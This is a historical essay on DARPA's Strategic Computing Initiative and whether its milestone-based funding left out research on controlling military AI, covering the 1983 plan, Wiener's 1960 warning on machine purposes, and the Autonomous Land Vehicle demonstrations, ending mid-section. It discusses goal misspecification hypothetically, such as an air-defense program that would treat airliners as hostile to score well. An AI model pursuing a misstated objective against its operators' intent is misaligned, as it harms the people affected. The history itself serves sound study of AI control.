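# DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative and the Missing Research on Controlling Military AI

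## How DARPA funded AI, and the claim that control was left out

The Strategic Computing Initiative was a computer research program run from 1983 to 1993 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for new and uncertain technology. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it beyond its ordinary computing budget. The program aimed to create machine intelligence, meaning computers that would see, hear, speak and think somewhat as people do, by advancing chips, machine design and AI software together. In their book-length history, *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) conclude that the program never achieved this goal, though it had some remarkable technical successes.

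The managers of Strategic Computing promised particular capabilities by particular dates, called milestones, and proved them in demonstrations staged for sponsors or the press. One criticism of funding research this way is that it leaves no room for asking how people can keep an intelligent machine under control, or how they can state its goal so that pursuing the goal gives them what they wanted. Control research is work on making a machine do what its operators intend, keeping it within limits, checking that it will stay there, and stopping or correcting it. Goal specification is the part of control research that deals with the objective itself. The criticism is plausible, but the way an agency hands out money is only one of several reasons a question can be missing from its budget.

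### An agency of program managers

President Eisenhower created DARPA (known as ARPA in some periods, including its first fourteen years) after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The armed services had been duplicating each other's missile programs, and the new agency's early job was largely to restrain them. It screened their ideas, stopped the ones without merit, and developed the others to proof of concept, when one of the services could take over. During the 1960s the agency shifted toward promoting new technology. Roland and Shiman write that the technical people who came to work there preferred promoting good technology to stopping bad technology.

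DARPA has always been small. In 1981, two years before Strategic Computing began, it had 147 employees, about half of them program managers, and a budget of $576.2 million. That was $7.68 million per program manager, roughly 150 times the budget per head in the Defense Department as a whole. Program managers choose universities and companies to do the research under contract, and the agency does none itself.

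In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta describe how the agency's programs usually work. A program manager, who serves three to five years, hears from the military what would be useful and from researchers what might be possible, then assembles a set of projects with technical goals that are ambitious but reachable within a fixed time and budget. The office director and ultimately the director of DARPA must approve the program. Projects that do not perform can lose their funding quickly. Cheney and Van Atta add that practice differs between offices and decades, and that their nine cases are not a random sample.

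So a topic gets onto DARPA's agenda when one well-placed person puts it there. The absence of a program is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because half a dozen people with different interests, in a different year, might have started one.

The stealth aircraft of the 1970s illustrates what DARPA wanted from a demonstration. DARPA had asked aircraft companies for a plane far less visible to radar, but the Air Force, which would have to buy it, saw little value in the idea. DARPA's managers decided that only a flight demonstration would convince anyone. Lockheed's prototypes flew successfully in 1977, an accelerated Air Force program followed at once, and the first F-117A arrived in 1981. Stealth suited this approach unusually well because, unlike machine intelligence, it had a measurable quantity, visibility to radar, that everybody involved wanted to reduce.

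### From open grants to stated objectives

DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist who had spent years studying how people and machines interact. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", he had hoped for a partnership of brain and computer that would think as no human brain ever had. The office gave most of its money to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and some of them held sustaining contracts that came up for renewal every three years. Approval could take only weeks or even days. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, said of the grants at Carnegie Mellon, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". The researchers described their plans to DARPA only in general terms.

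If control research needs trust and freedom, the 1960s were the decade best suited to it, so they are a useful comparison for later periods. The comparison is imperfect because only a small circle had that freedom. The office usually filled its vacancies by inviting people from the community it funded. Licklider apparently reviewed the proposal for Project MAC, MIT's big computing project, without outside advice after helping to develop it, and he later went to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found hardly any accusations of favoritism, but they report a worry that views held at a few rich centers can crowd out ideas from elsewhere. Licklider's own vision may also have mattered. He pictured the computer helping a person at the keyboard, and someone who pictures computing that way has little reason to ask what the machine would do unattended.

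Defense research funding changed with the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield added a provision against basic research by the Defense Department to the 1970 defense appropriation because he believed the department should support only work that led directly to military applications. Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the department had already changed its policies and kept the changes. Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, remembered more paperwork and a shift toward development. He also remembered writing descriptions of AI for Congress that stressed its possible impact and played down the theory.

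George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became director of DARPA in 1975, went much further. He asked six questions about every proposal: what limits current practice, what the state of the technology is, what is new in the idea, what would measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term" exams are, and how he would know that the work was making progress. He recalled a group of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get the money to good people and ask nothing. He thought this irresponsible. He sent proposals back until they had concrete "deliverables" and "milestones", cut speech research drastically when it missed its benchmarks, and drove out Licklider, who had returned for a second term. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 percent of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied research, but by the second half of the decade the proportions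 had roughly reversed. Roland and Shiman add that, by all accounts, some of this was good for AI.

DARPA still uses the questions. The version it now publishes, which Cheney and Van Atta reproduce, has eight. One of them, "What are the risks?", is not among the six in Roland and Shiman. In an agency that takes pride in "high-risk/high-payoff" projects, risk most naturally means the chance that the research fails. A proposer could answer that the machine might work and then do something terrible, but neither list requires anyone to consider that possibility.

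Heilmeier's questions do not rule out control research either. A goal such as "the vehicle will stop within two meters of a command, 99 times in 100" has a measure of success and is easy to test. It is much harder to devise a mid-term exam for "does this objective express what the commander wants?" So if requiring stated objectives and dated tests did keep some questions from being studied, it should have limited research on goal specification more than research on stopping distances.

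Robert Kahn, who took over the computing office in 1979, won back part of the money for basic research. Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, wanted applications that industry could build. The 1983 plan for Strategic Computing reflected both men's priorities.

### What people called it at the time

Nobody at DARPA in 1983 talked about "AI alignment", so searching old documents for modern phrases would suggest a gap even if the research existed. Engineers of the period used other terms. Reliability was the likelihood that a system would keep performing its function without failing. Verification meant showing, by proof or systematic checking, that a system met its stated requirements. Software safety dealt with programs whose behavior could injure people, including programs that worked exactly as written. "Man in the loop" meant that a person had to approve or carry out some step,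 usually firing the weapon.

These overlap, but together they don't cover all of control research. Suppose an air-defense program is instructed to let as few hostile aircraft through as possible. Reliability engineers would want it to run all night. Verification would establish that it fires if and only if the written conditions hold. A man in the loop could refuse a shot if he had enough time and information to judge. But a program that counts only the hostile aircraft it misses would do best by treating every doubtful blip as hostile, including airliners, and it could still pass verification because the fault is in the instruction it is checked against. The old vocabulary covers this problem, goal specification, least well, so a fair search has to look for discussion of it under any name.

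The question of control had been raised in print by May 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal *Science*. Wiener discussed machines that learn, such as a checkers program that had come to beat the man who wrote it. He argued that such a machine can arrive at strategies its makers did not foresee, and may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. If they cannot interfere, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His military example was a machine trained on war games, which may win on points but sacrifice the country's survival if the scoring differs from what the country wants.

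Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them. This answers the fear that computers will rebel, but Wiener was mainly concerned with a programmer who specifies the wrong thing and a machine that carries it out. The problem of purpose was therefore being debated in print two years before DARPA had a computing office, though this doesn't show that the people who later ran the office had it in mind.

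### Undone science and the quarrel over military money

Research on controlling military AI would fit two definitions of what sociologists call "undone science." Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term for areas of research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civic groups often identify as deserving more work. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* quotes a narrower definition from the same literature, which confines the term to missing research on a technology's risks and uncertainties.

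The reasoning behind the concept comes largely from David Hess, a co-author of the 2010 article. He argues that knowledge tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of the privileged, because elites set the agendas of public and private funders and research grows more complex and expensive. Hess calls this only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some projects need no grant. His later book *Undone Science* (2016) connects the idea to "mobilized counterpublics", the activists, advocates and entrepreneurs who press for change in an industry.

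On this view, work counts as missing only if somebody asked for it at the time, so a gap first noticed in 2026 is hindsight. Jeff Howard's study of industrial chlorine, one of the four cases in Frickel and colleagues, complicates this by suggesting that a gap may go unmentioned until someone challenges the prevailing approach. Regulators in the United States and Canada judged chlorinated chemicals one at a time, while Greenpeace and a binational advisory commission wanted to presume the whole class dangerous. The challengers argued that testing tens of thousands of substances, perhaps hundreds of thousands, one by one was impossible. If so, calls for more tests helped sustain a system that could not work. Large military computer programs raise a similar difficulty, since they can reach far more states than anyone could test.

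In another of the cases, Joanna Kempner interviewed scientists about "forbidden knowledge" and found that some avoided topics under pressure from outside groups, often privately. Such choices can change a field's agenda even when its funding hardly changes, which weakens explanations based only on money. Three of the four cases concern health and the environment, and Frickel and colleagues leave open how far their findings generalize, so applying the concept to military computing is an extrapolation.

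Historians have argued about the effect of defense money mostly in physics. Paul Forman opened the debate in 1987 with an article on the origins of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. According to Forman's figures, which Kaiser (2020) reviews in a lecture at MIT, American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of it in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, although the United States had established the civilian National Science Foundation in the meantime. Forman concluded that this patronage had turned physics as a whole toward applied work and military techniques, even in areas that physicists regarded as basic.

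In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles argues that physics flourished under the same patronage. Particle physics, which had no obvious use in war, grew along with the electronics that the services wanted, and physics became more diverse. Kevles also holds that physicists largely kept their intellectual autonomy. Some individual careers support him. The physicist Marlan Scully, for example, did extensive work on the foundations of quantum optics alongside research on devices.

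The two historians largely agree about where the money came from but disagree about what physics would have become without it, which no archive can settle. For control research, it is more useful to note that both could be right. A field can expand 25-fold, in all directions that interest its members, and still neglect one question whose answer no funder needs. Totals will not reveal that neglect, so someone has to pick a particular question and follow it through the years.

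Naomi Oreskes's study of oceanography under the US Navy is the closest parallel to the claim about DARPA. Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023) summarize her cases in their review of her book, *Science on a Mission*. The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water, so Navy funding produced knowledge about the thermocline, the layer where ocean temperature changes rapidly, which almost everyone else had ignored. The same priorities sidelined marine biology because it had no bearing on the Navy's mission, and so discouraged research on the harm that Navy technology did to sea life. That research came when physical oceanographers wanted to measure the ocean's temperature with sound, and public and political pressure forced them to study the effects on marine mammals first. Researchers and sponsors shared what Oreskes calls a "context of motivation," a phrase that *Exploring the Depths of Scientific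 Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights, and nobody had plotted to suppress anything.

Oreskes also found that oceanographers later described their work as purer and less military than it had been. Historians of DARPA face a similar problem. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book and then withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman never had complete access to DARPA's files, and some of their best documents came from the garages and attics of former employees. The veterans they interviewed wanted to talk about technology and avoid people and politics. A veteran's memory that nobody worried about control at the time therefore deserves some caution.

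### Four explanations and what each predicts

If control research was scarce in DARPA's AI programs, the explanation that matters most to the claim is that the funding structure excluded it. If that explanation is right, someone in or near a project should have raised a control question that then lost money, staff or time as a milestone approached. Control problems with a measurable test should have fared better than those without one, and similar researchers funded on other terms should have done more of the missing work. A strong version of the explanation blames milestones as such, while a weaker one blames only the choice of milestones. A program that made control itself the thing to demonstrate, and succeeded, would refute only the strong version. Scored tests and contests, which DARPA used heavily in later years, offer another way to distinguish the two.

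Research on control may have been missing because the machines were too weak to need it. A vehicle that cannot find the road poses no deep problem of control, since someone can just switch it off. If this explanation is right, the projects' failures should mostly be cases where the systems could not do their tasks, participants should have regarded control as premature, and interest in it should rise as systems approach real use, whatever the form of the contracts. Early and specific warnings from people who knew the systems would count against it. So would evidence that quite stupid software was already in a position to do serious harm, because Wiener's worry depends as much on how fast a machine acts and whether its actions can be undone as on how intelligent it is.

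Lack of interest among researchers is harder to establish. It should have produced no proposals, whereas exclusion by the funder should have left rejected or shrunken ones. Uninterested researchers should also have chosen other problems when their grants let them choose, as they did in Licklider's decade. If the no-questions money of the 1960s produced no more control research than the milestone money of the 1980s, the case against milestones is much weaker. Missing proposals are ambiguous, however, because researchers learn what an agency pays for and stop asking for the rest, much as Kempner's scientists dropped topics without anyone forbidding them. Work by AI researchers who did not depend on DARPA is better evidence of what they cared about.

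The remaining possibility is that the research existed, in other agencies' budgets or under the older names. This is the easiest explanation to check because it requires a body of work, such as proofs about programs, studies of software hazards, and rules for human approval of weapons. If that work existed and the people building intelligent machines used its results, little was missing. But if they never used them, or if the methods suited small fixed programs and failed on AI, there was a real gap between the two communities. Research on verification also would not have addressed goal specification unless someone doing it asked whether the requirements were right.

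These explanations are compatible. When machines are weak, a sponsor risks little by ignoring control, and a sponsor who ignores it gives researchers no reason to take an interest. The explanations are easiest to tell apart in cases where someone raised the question of control and a funding decision followed.

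## The 1983 Strategic Computing plan: what it asked for and how it measured success

DARPA made its case for Strategic Computing in a plan dated 28 October 1983. In 69 pages and five appendices, the agency told Congress, the armed services and the computing profession what it would fund, when results were due and how it would judge them. If DARPA's way of funding research kept the control of military AI off the agenda, research on control should already be missing from this plan.

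### Five layers and three years of money

DARPA arranged the program as a stack of five layers. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consisted of the computers, networks and chip-making services that all the researchers would share. The second was microelectronics, including chips made of gallium arsenide, which withstands radiation better than silicon. The third was new machines, especially parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. These would run the fourth layer, "intelligent functions": vision, speech, the understanding of ordinary English, and expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. The top layer consisted of three military applications: a vehicle that would drive itself across country, a Pilot's Associate to help a fighter pilot with routine chores and tactics, and a battle management system for the commander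 of an aircraft carrier group. DARPA called the middle three layers the technology base.

| Planned spending, millions of dollars | Fiscal 1984 | Fiscal 1985 | Fiscal 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Program support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

DARPA left the amounts for later years open, "to be determined by program progress", but estimated about $600 million for the first five years. The applications fill much of the plan's text but took only 12 percent of the first year's budget and 18 percent of the third's. DARPA expected spending on them to climb rapidly in the late 1980s.

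According to Roland and Shiman, actual spending was $49.1 million in fiscal 1984 and $62.9 million in 1985, compared with the $95 million planned for 1985. AI received about $6.4 million in 1984, or 13 percent of the total, which was less than any other layer received. Early research on controlling intelligent software would probably have needed funding from that share.

### Kahn's push and Cooper's pull

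Development can proceed through the layers in either direction. Better chips make better machines possible, and so on up to the applications, or an application determines what the layer beneath it must do, and so on down to the chips. Kahn, at the computing office, favored the first approach, technology push, but Cooper, his director, insisted on the second, technology pull. Roland and Shiman follow the argument through successive drafts of the plan.

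In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years on three fields he considered ready to advance: microelectronics, supercomputers and AI. He expected only one or two specific military applications to make much progress in that time. He thought good research would lead to good uses, but that nobody could describe those uses beforehand. He often compared demanding a description to asking Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

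Cooper, who had earlier run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, wanted to know what the research would let a commander in the field do, by what date, and how to tell along the way whether it was on course. When he privately raised the idea with members of Congress and their aides, they were friendly but warned him that a request for $600 or $700 million in new funding needed a clear, forceful proposal. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes his success in Washington largely to his being willing to name specific applications.

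Indifference from the armed services could have been enough to end the program. Admirals and generals had little reason to care about chip design, but they might well back a system that helped a pilot hit a target. DARPA therefore gave each service its own project. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the autonomous vehicle was for the Army, the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and battle management for the Navy.

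The plan's urgency came from competition with Japan. In October 1981 Japan's trade and industry ministry had announced a ten-year program to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human intelligence. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the Japanese were about to take the lead in AI, an American invention, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat and ought to spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting. Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to investigate and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat as an argument, "unabashedly" by his own later account.

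Congress approved the money, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. Senators sharply questioned Cooper about machines making firing decisions, but at a hearing on missile defense. For Strategic Computing itself, Roland and Shiman record pressure from Congress to show a military payoff and to stay ahead of Japan, neither of which gave DARPA a reason to fund research on control.

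Kahn's second draft, in May 1983, included military applications but gave them only $130.5 million out of $689 million. That September, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, rewrite the plan. Kahn found her version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the time lines Cooper still wanted if the document named no author. To get the dates, he asked experts around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. Most of them belonged to the research community DARPA already funded, so the milestones were largely forecasts by people who stood to gain from the program.

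In the finished plan, applications "drive requirements" for the intelligent functions, which drive requirements for the machines, which in turn drive requirements for the chips. Roland and Shiman point out that application managers therefore had to start designing systems around technology that did not exist yet, or fall back on what they could already buy.

The drafts give only modest support to the idea that technology pull squeezed out control research. It could have done so because an autonomous vehicle needs vision to cross a field in front of visitors, but nobody has to show that it will stay within its limits elsewhere. Yet most control research was already missing from Kahn's 1982 proposal, the draft least bound to applications and dates. The proposal lists sixteen AI topics, from distributed databases to image understanding, and only one, "reasoning and explanation capabilities",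 comes near control research. Cooper's milestones therefore can't explain why the rest was missing. Kahn was already writing for Cooper by then, so the draft isn't a pure record of what researchers would have chosen, but it is the closest thing to one in the program's early history.

Between drafts, DARPA reduced the sixteen topics to twelve in May and four in October, keeping only vision, speech, natural language and expert systems as general research areas at the start. It left planning and reasoning to the individual applications because it considered them less developed and heavily dependent on the task. Planning turns a goal into a series of actions. A researcher who wanted to study how to state goals for machines would most naturally have worked on planning, which was now left to teams building particular systems to a schedule.

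### What counted as a good application

DARPA weighed eight factors in choosing the applications. Each application had to offer a major increase in defense capability in realistic combat and drive the technology forward by demanding an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance. It also had to produce new engineering know-how in AI software and test the technology at a realistic scale. It should serve as an experimental test bed with stability, access and visibility, and draw on the equipment and experienced people of an existing military program. Together, the applications had to involve all three services, and each should help transfer the technology to them.

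Of the eight factors, the one about scale comes closest to a concern with control. DARPA wanted to guard against unexpected changes in performance when a system moved from the laboratory to the real world, but its concern was only whether the system would still work. None of the factors deals with how much harm a system could do if it went wrong, or how easily a person could stop it.

An agency that wanted to learn about control might have looked for applications where mistakes would do little harm. DARPA's choices were not reckless by that standard, since a person stayed in charge in two of the three applications and the vehicle in the main example only scouted. But the plan also lists weapons delivery among the missions such vehicles could support.

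### What counted as success

The vision research shows how the dated objectives worked. DARPA started from the vehicle, which was to cover up to 50 kilometers of open country at speeds up to 60 kilometers an hour. The state of the art was a university cart that steered itself down a corridor, and its computer needed 15 minutes to work out each meter. At a walking pace, that would take about a thousand times more computing power. For the vehicle's long-range goals, DARPA estimated a trillion operations a second, at a time when machines of reasonable cost managed fewer than 100 million. The objectives for vision were:

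- **Fiscal 1986:** model and recognize simple terrain with crude objects.
- **Fiscal 1988:** recognize landmarks in simple terrain and match them with maps.
- **Fiscal 1990:** do the same for landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, using rich descriptions of objects.
- **Fiscal 1992:** perform reconnaissance in a changing environment.

These are sensible steps, each harder than the last, but DARPA set no error rates for them. A system could count as recognizing obstacles whether it succeeded nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand. Elsewhere DARPA did ask for the software that sorted and retrieved text to be at least 95 percent accurate, and Kahn's May draft had called for identifying military hardware a mile away with 90 percent accuracy. But an accuracy figure treats all errors alike. Mistaking a truck for a tank could get the truck's driver killed, yet it lowers the score no more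 than mistaking a tank for a truck.

For the program as a whole, DARPA laid down four rules of evaluation:

1. Chip makers would propose performance specifications, such as resistance to radiation, and DARPA would evaluate the finished chips against them.
2. Competing machines would run benchmarks, which are standard programs that allow a comparison. DARPA suggested radar or sonar analysis, the evaluation of a set of rules, and war games.
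3. Vision, speech, language and expert systems would have to meet the requirements of the military applications.
4. The services' existing methods and criteria would apply to the applications themselves. For the Pilot's Associate, this meant measuring combat performance on instrumented flight ranges, with the Associate and without it.

The comparison proposed for the Pilot's Associate is a good test. It is better than a demonstration in one respect, because flying with and without the software shows whether it helped, not just whether it worked on one occasion. Software that misread the pilot's wishes or interrupted at the wrong moment would lower the score, so the test could catch many failures of control even if nobody was looking for them. It would be less likely to catch rare failures, which may never occur in a limited number of flights, or failures in situations that nobody thought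 to include in the exercise.

The rules form a chain in which the services' criteria are used to judge the applications, the applications set the requirements for the intelligent functions, and those requirements shape the machines and chips. Somebody checks each part against the requirements of the level above, but nobody is assigned to check whether the services' criteria are the right ones, which is the question of goal specification. DARPA adopted those criteria because this would "simplify comparison" with existing equipment. Presumably most of them were developed for equipment with human operators, who could make up for a badly stated objective.

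### The radar that lost four aircraft

The plan opens its military argument with a failure in "a recent conflict". One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to find and track aircraft automatically, follow their maneuvers and ignore decoys. The other side owned the same radar and invented a tactic against it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and suddenly split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the group's average position until it had lost all four aircraft.

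In a simplified version of the trick, the four planes fly away from a common point at equal speed, one each to the north, south, east and west. Their average position stays at that point, so once each plane is five kilometers out, a radar that follows the average is aimed at empty sky five kilometers from every plane.

According to DARPA, the fix was logically simple, but forces in the field could not program it into the radar. Engineers at home had to re-create the situation, write and evaluate new software, and have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days even in a crash program. DARPA blamed the radar's inflexibility and proposed expert systems because people could change the systems' rules quickly.

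This diagnosis is fair but incomplete. The radar probably treated a tight group of aircraft as one target and followed its center, as a substitute for tracking each aircraft, which is what its operators wanted. The substitute works as long as the planes stay together. An enemy with the same radar could find out when it fails and fly accordingly. This is a small example of the problem Norbert Wiener raised in 1960, in which a machine's objective differs slightly from what people want. A more flexible radar would have recovered sooner, but it would still have lost the first four aircraft.

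If a crew can rewrite a machine's rules on the spot, people can correct it quickly, which is part of controlling it. But the slow repair included a step in which engineers evaluated the new software before anyone relied on it, and a repair in the field might skip that step. DARPA also planned systems that would change their own software. The battle management system was to modify its own expert system after every phase of an engagement, and Pilot's Associates would automatically exchange some of what they had newly "learned". In both cases the software in use would differ from the tested version, and the four rules of evaluation do not provide for retesting a program after it changes.

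### Control questions in the plan

DARPA's planners had heard the main worry about autonomous weapons from military commanders. They wrote that commanders "remain particularly concerned" about the role of autonomous systems during the transition from peace to hostilities, when rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may fire) may change quickly. A machine sent out under one set of rules might have to obey another an hour later, so the commanders were raising the specific problem of how to correct a machine's instructions during a mission.

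The next paragraph of the plan concerns defense against nuclear missiles. DARPA expected that systems would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely, and that the factors behind each decision would be very complex and unpredictable. These passages count against the idea that everyone in 1983 thought it was too early to work on control. But they appear in DARPA's case for more powerful computers, in a chapter that ends with requests for more capability, greater survivability and better interfaces between people and machines. None of the dated objectives for the intelligent functions requires a system to accept a changed rule of engagement and act on it. The time line for the carrier group lists rules of engagement as one item of knowledge to load into the software, alongside system characteristics and standard procedures.

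In the plan, people supply the goals. Autonomous vehicles "accept high-level goal statements or task descriptions", which for navigation means a destination and constraints on the possible routes. These constraints are a basic form of control, since an operator could use one to keep the vehicle out of a village. The research starts after the vehicle has its instructions and covers route planning, obstacles and landmarks. In the introduction, DARPA predicted that intelligent machines would leave people more time "to define objectives and to render judgments". On this view, humans already state objectives well. Nothing in the plan deals with a vehicle that satisfies its instructions in a way its commander would have forbidden.

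Battle management is a partial exception, because the plan included some work on goal specification for this funded application. The system would rank courses of action by how well they protected friendly forces, damaged the enemy and respected the rules of engagement. DARPA recognized that such goals often conflict. It observed that no existing system directly helped with "multi-attribute value reconciliation", the weighing of several aims against each other, and planned to develop aids for it. This was easier than specifying goals for the autonomous vehicle, because the commander made the final choice and could overrule a bad weighting.

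DARPA also planned to fund work on how AI systems explain their reasoning, which is the closest the plan comes to general research on control. It wrote that expert systems were not "black boxes", because they could explain the reasoning behind a decision. Better explanation was one of the advances it sought in the technology base, and by the end of the program it wanted users to be able to discuss a system's assessments and plans with it aloud.

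Explanation is a limited form of control. An expert system can show which rules led to its advice, which may help a user spot a bad rule but does not reveal a missing one. Explanation also requires a person with time to read or listen. Missile defense would have no such person, and a vehicle far behind enemy lines might not have one either. The evaluation rules include no test of whether explanations were accurate or helped anyone catch a mistake.

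The plan also said that the computers controlling autonomous vehicles would need "high reliability", with spare components to take over when others failed. This would protect only against a computer breaking down during a mission.

None of this amounted to a separate effort on control, which has no line in the budget and no target date in the objectives. A small project might be listed in the fourth appendix, in the work breakdown that DARPA used for budgeting, but most of that breakdown is illegible in the copy in the Pentagon's technical archive.

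Roland and Shiman's account of 1984 partly makes up for this. DARPA divided the work that year into twelve programs, each with its own manager. Five were for applications, four for AI, and one each for infrastructure, microelectronics and machine design. None was for control, verification or safety. Of the 39 research contracts DARPA awarded in the first year, the only one in expert systems went to General Electric for work on reasoning under uncertainty. That work had some bearing on control, since a program has to detect its own uncertainty before it can stop and request human input. Larger contracts may also have included relevant studies. The record supports the conclusion that DARPA gave control no program, manager or milestone, but not that it spent nothing on control.

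Specialists who assessed the plan in its first two years mostly asked whether it could work. Mark Stefik (1985), in *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, judged it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and troubled by problems of definition, but basically sound. In December 1984, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the applications despite the doubts of two members. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored the glamorous and speculative over what was doable.

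The other, Robert Everett, had helped to build SAGE, the computerized air defense system of the 1950s. He wrote that the military needed a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" rather than more computing power. This is close to asking for goal specification, since it means finding out what you want before you build a machine to get it. Everett meant it as a criticism of the program's usefulness, not as a warning of danger. His objection appeared deep inside a report that endorsed Strategic Computing, which had already been running for a year. Roland and Shiman conclude that he and Brooks had little power to shape the program.

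## The Autonomous Land Vehicle and its public demonstrations, 1984–1988

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the showpiece of the three applications in the 1983 plan. It was an eight-wheeled truck, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, that drove itself around a test site near Denver in front of officials and reporters. It is also the best-documented case in Strategic Computing of scheduled demonstrations displacing research, an effect that Roland and Shiman call "the tyranny of the demonstration". The displaced research they describe was on computer vision, and the evidence that the same pressure displaced research on controlling military AI is much weaker.

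### Kelly's schedule

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager behind the vehicle, was an engineer who had been funding odd mechanical creatures, including a robot that did backflips. Kahn had wanted an underwater vehicle, which would have no terrain to cross, but the Navy already had secret programs in underwater navigation, so he reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the Army. Kelly wanted it to walk, until colleagues persuaded him that wheels would be far less trouble.

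Vision was the hard part. Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what dates would be reasonable. Kelly thought the researchers were being much too cautious, so by his own account he "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. They objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers still thought was too hard. Kelly deliberately set ambitious targets because he shared Cooper's belief in technology pull.

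In August 1984 DARPA awarded the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million over 42 months to build the vehicle, with an option for another $6 million over 24 months. The University of Maryland would supply the first vision software. DARPA wanted a company that could assemble large systems and did not expect it to be at the forefront of AI. At least one bidder also seems to have treated AI expertise as secondary. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls being called in at the last minute to improve a 300-page proposal that covered the problem, the company and the management plan but had no technical approach.

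Ohlander ran the general vision research separately, from a different office, and its contracts took longer to award. Carnegie Mellon received its contract in January 1985 and MIT in August, almost two years after DARPA announced Strategic Computing. So the engineers started work before most of the researchers whose results they were supposed to use. In late 1984, DARPA also added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may have added it to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta could no longer risk using experimental technology, so it bought most of the components off the shelf.

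Martin Marietta's engineers published their targets after the first run, in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985). The table compares those targets with what the vehicle did. For November 1987, it uses the later target given by Roland and Shiman.

| Demonstration | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h, with more than 75% steered from the camera | 1,016 m at an average of 3.5 km/h, with 86% steered from the camera |
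| November 1985 | 5 km of road at 10 km/h, with sharp corners, steered entirely from sensors | 5 km at 10 km/h |
| 1986 | 20 km of road at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: steering around obstacles, and up to 20 km/h on a stretch without any |
| 1987, cross-country | 10 km at 5 km/h | Several kilometers at 3.5 to 5 km/h, in trials that began in August |
| November 1987, on the road | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 10 km/h | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 14 km/h, and up to 8 km/h around plastic trash cans |

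The 1985 results come from Roland and Shiman and from *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (1985), by the Army researchers Leighty and Lane. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (1987), another paper by Martin Marietta's engineers (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues), reports the 1986 results. The cross-country speeds come from a history of the field in the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

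The first demonstration was considered a success, although the vehicle's average speed was well below the target of 5 km/h. Lockheed Martin, which Martin Marietta later became part of, says 80 military and academic officials attended. DARPA announced that the vehicle had gone 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. But according to the National Research Council's history, a Japanese laboratory's vehicle followed roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977, using special hardware to track white lines. DARPA's figure can be right only if it excludes such vehicles.

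DARPA also changed the targets. Lowrie and colleagues scheduled obstacles for the 1986 demonstration, but DARPA instead required them at a less formal review that October and at the formal demonstration in 1987. The vehicle could therefore pass its demonstrations while falling about a year behind the published timetable.

### How the vehicle followed a road

To follow a road, the computers had to turn a series of television pictures into steering commands. Software first separated the road pixels from the rest. It then traced the boundary between them and calculated where the road's edges lay on the ground, in meters from the vehicle. A second program plotted a smooth path down the middle, and a third steered the vehicle along it.

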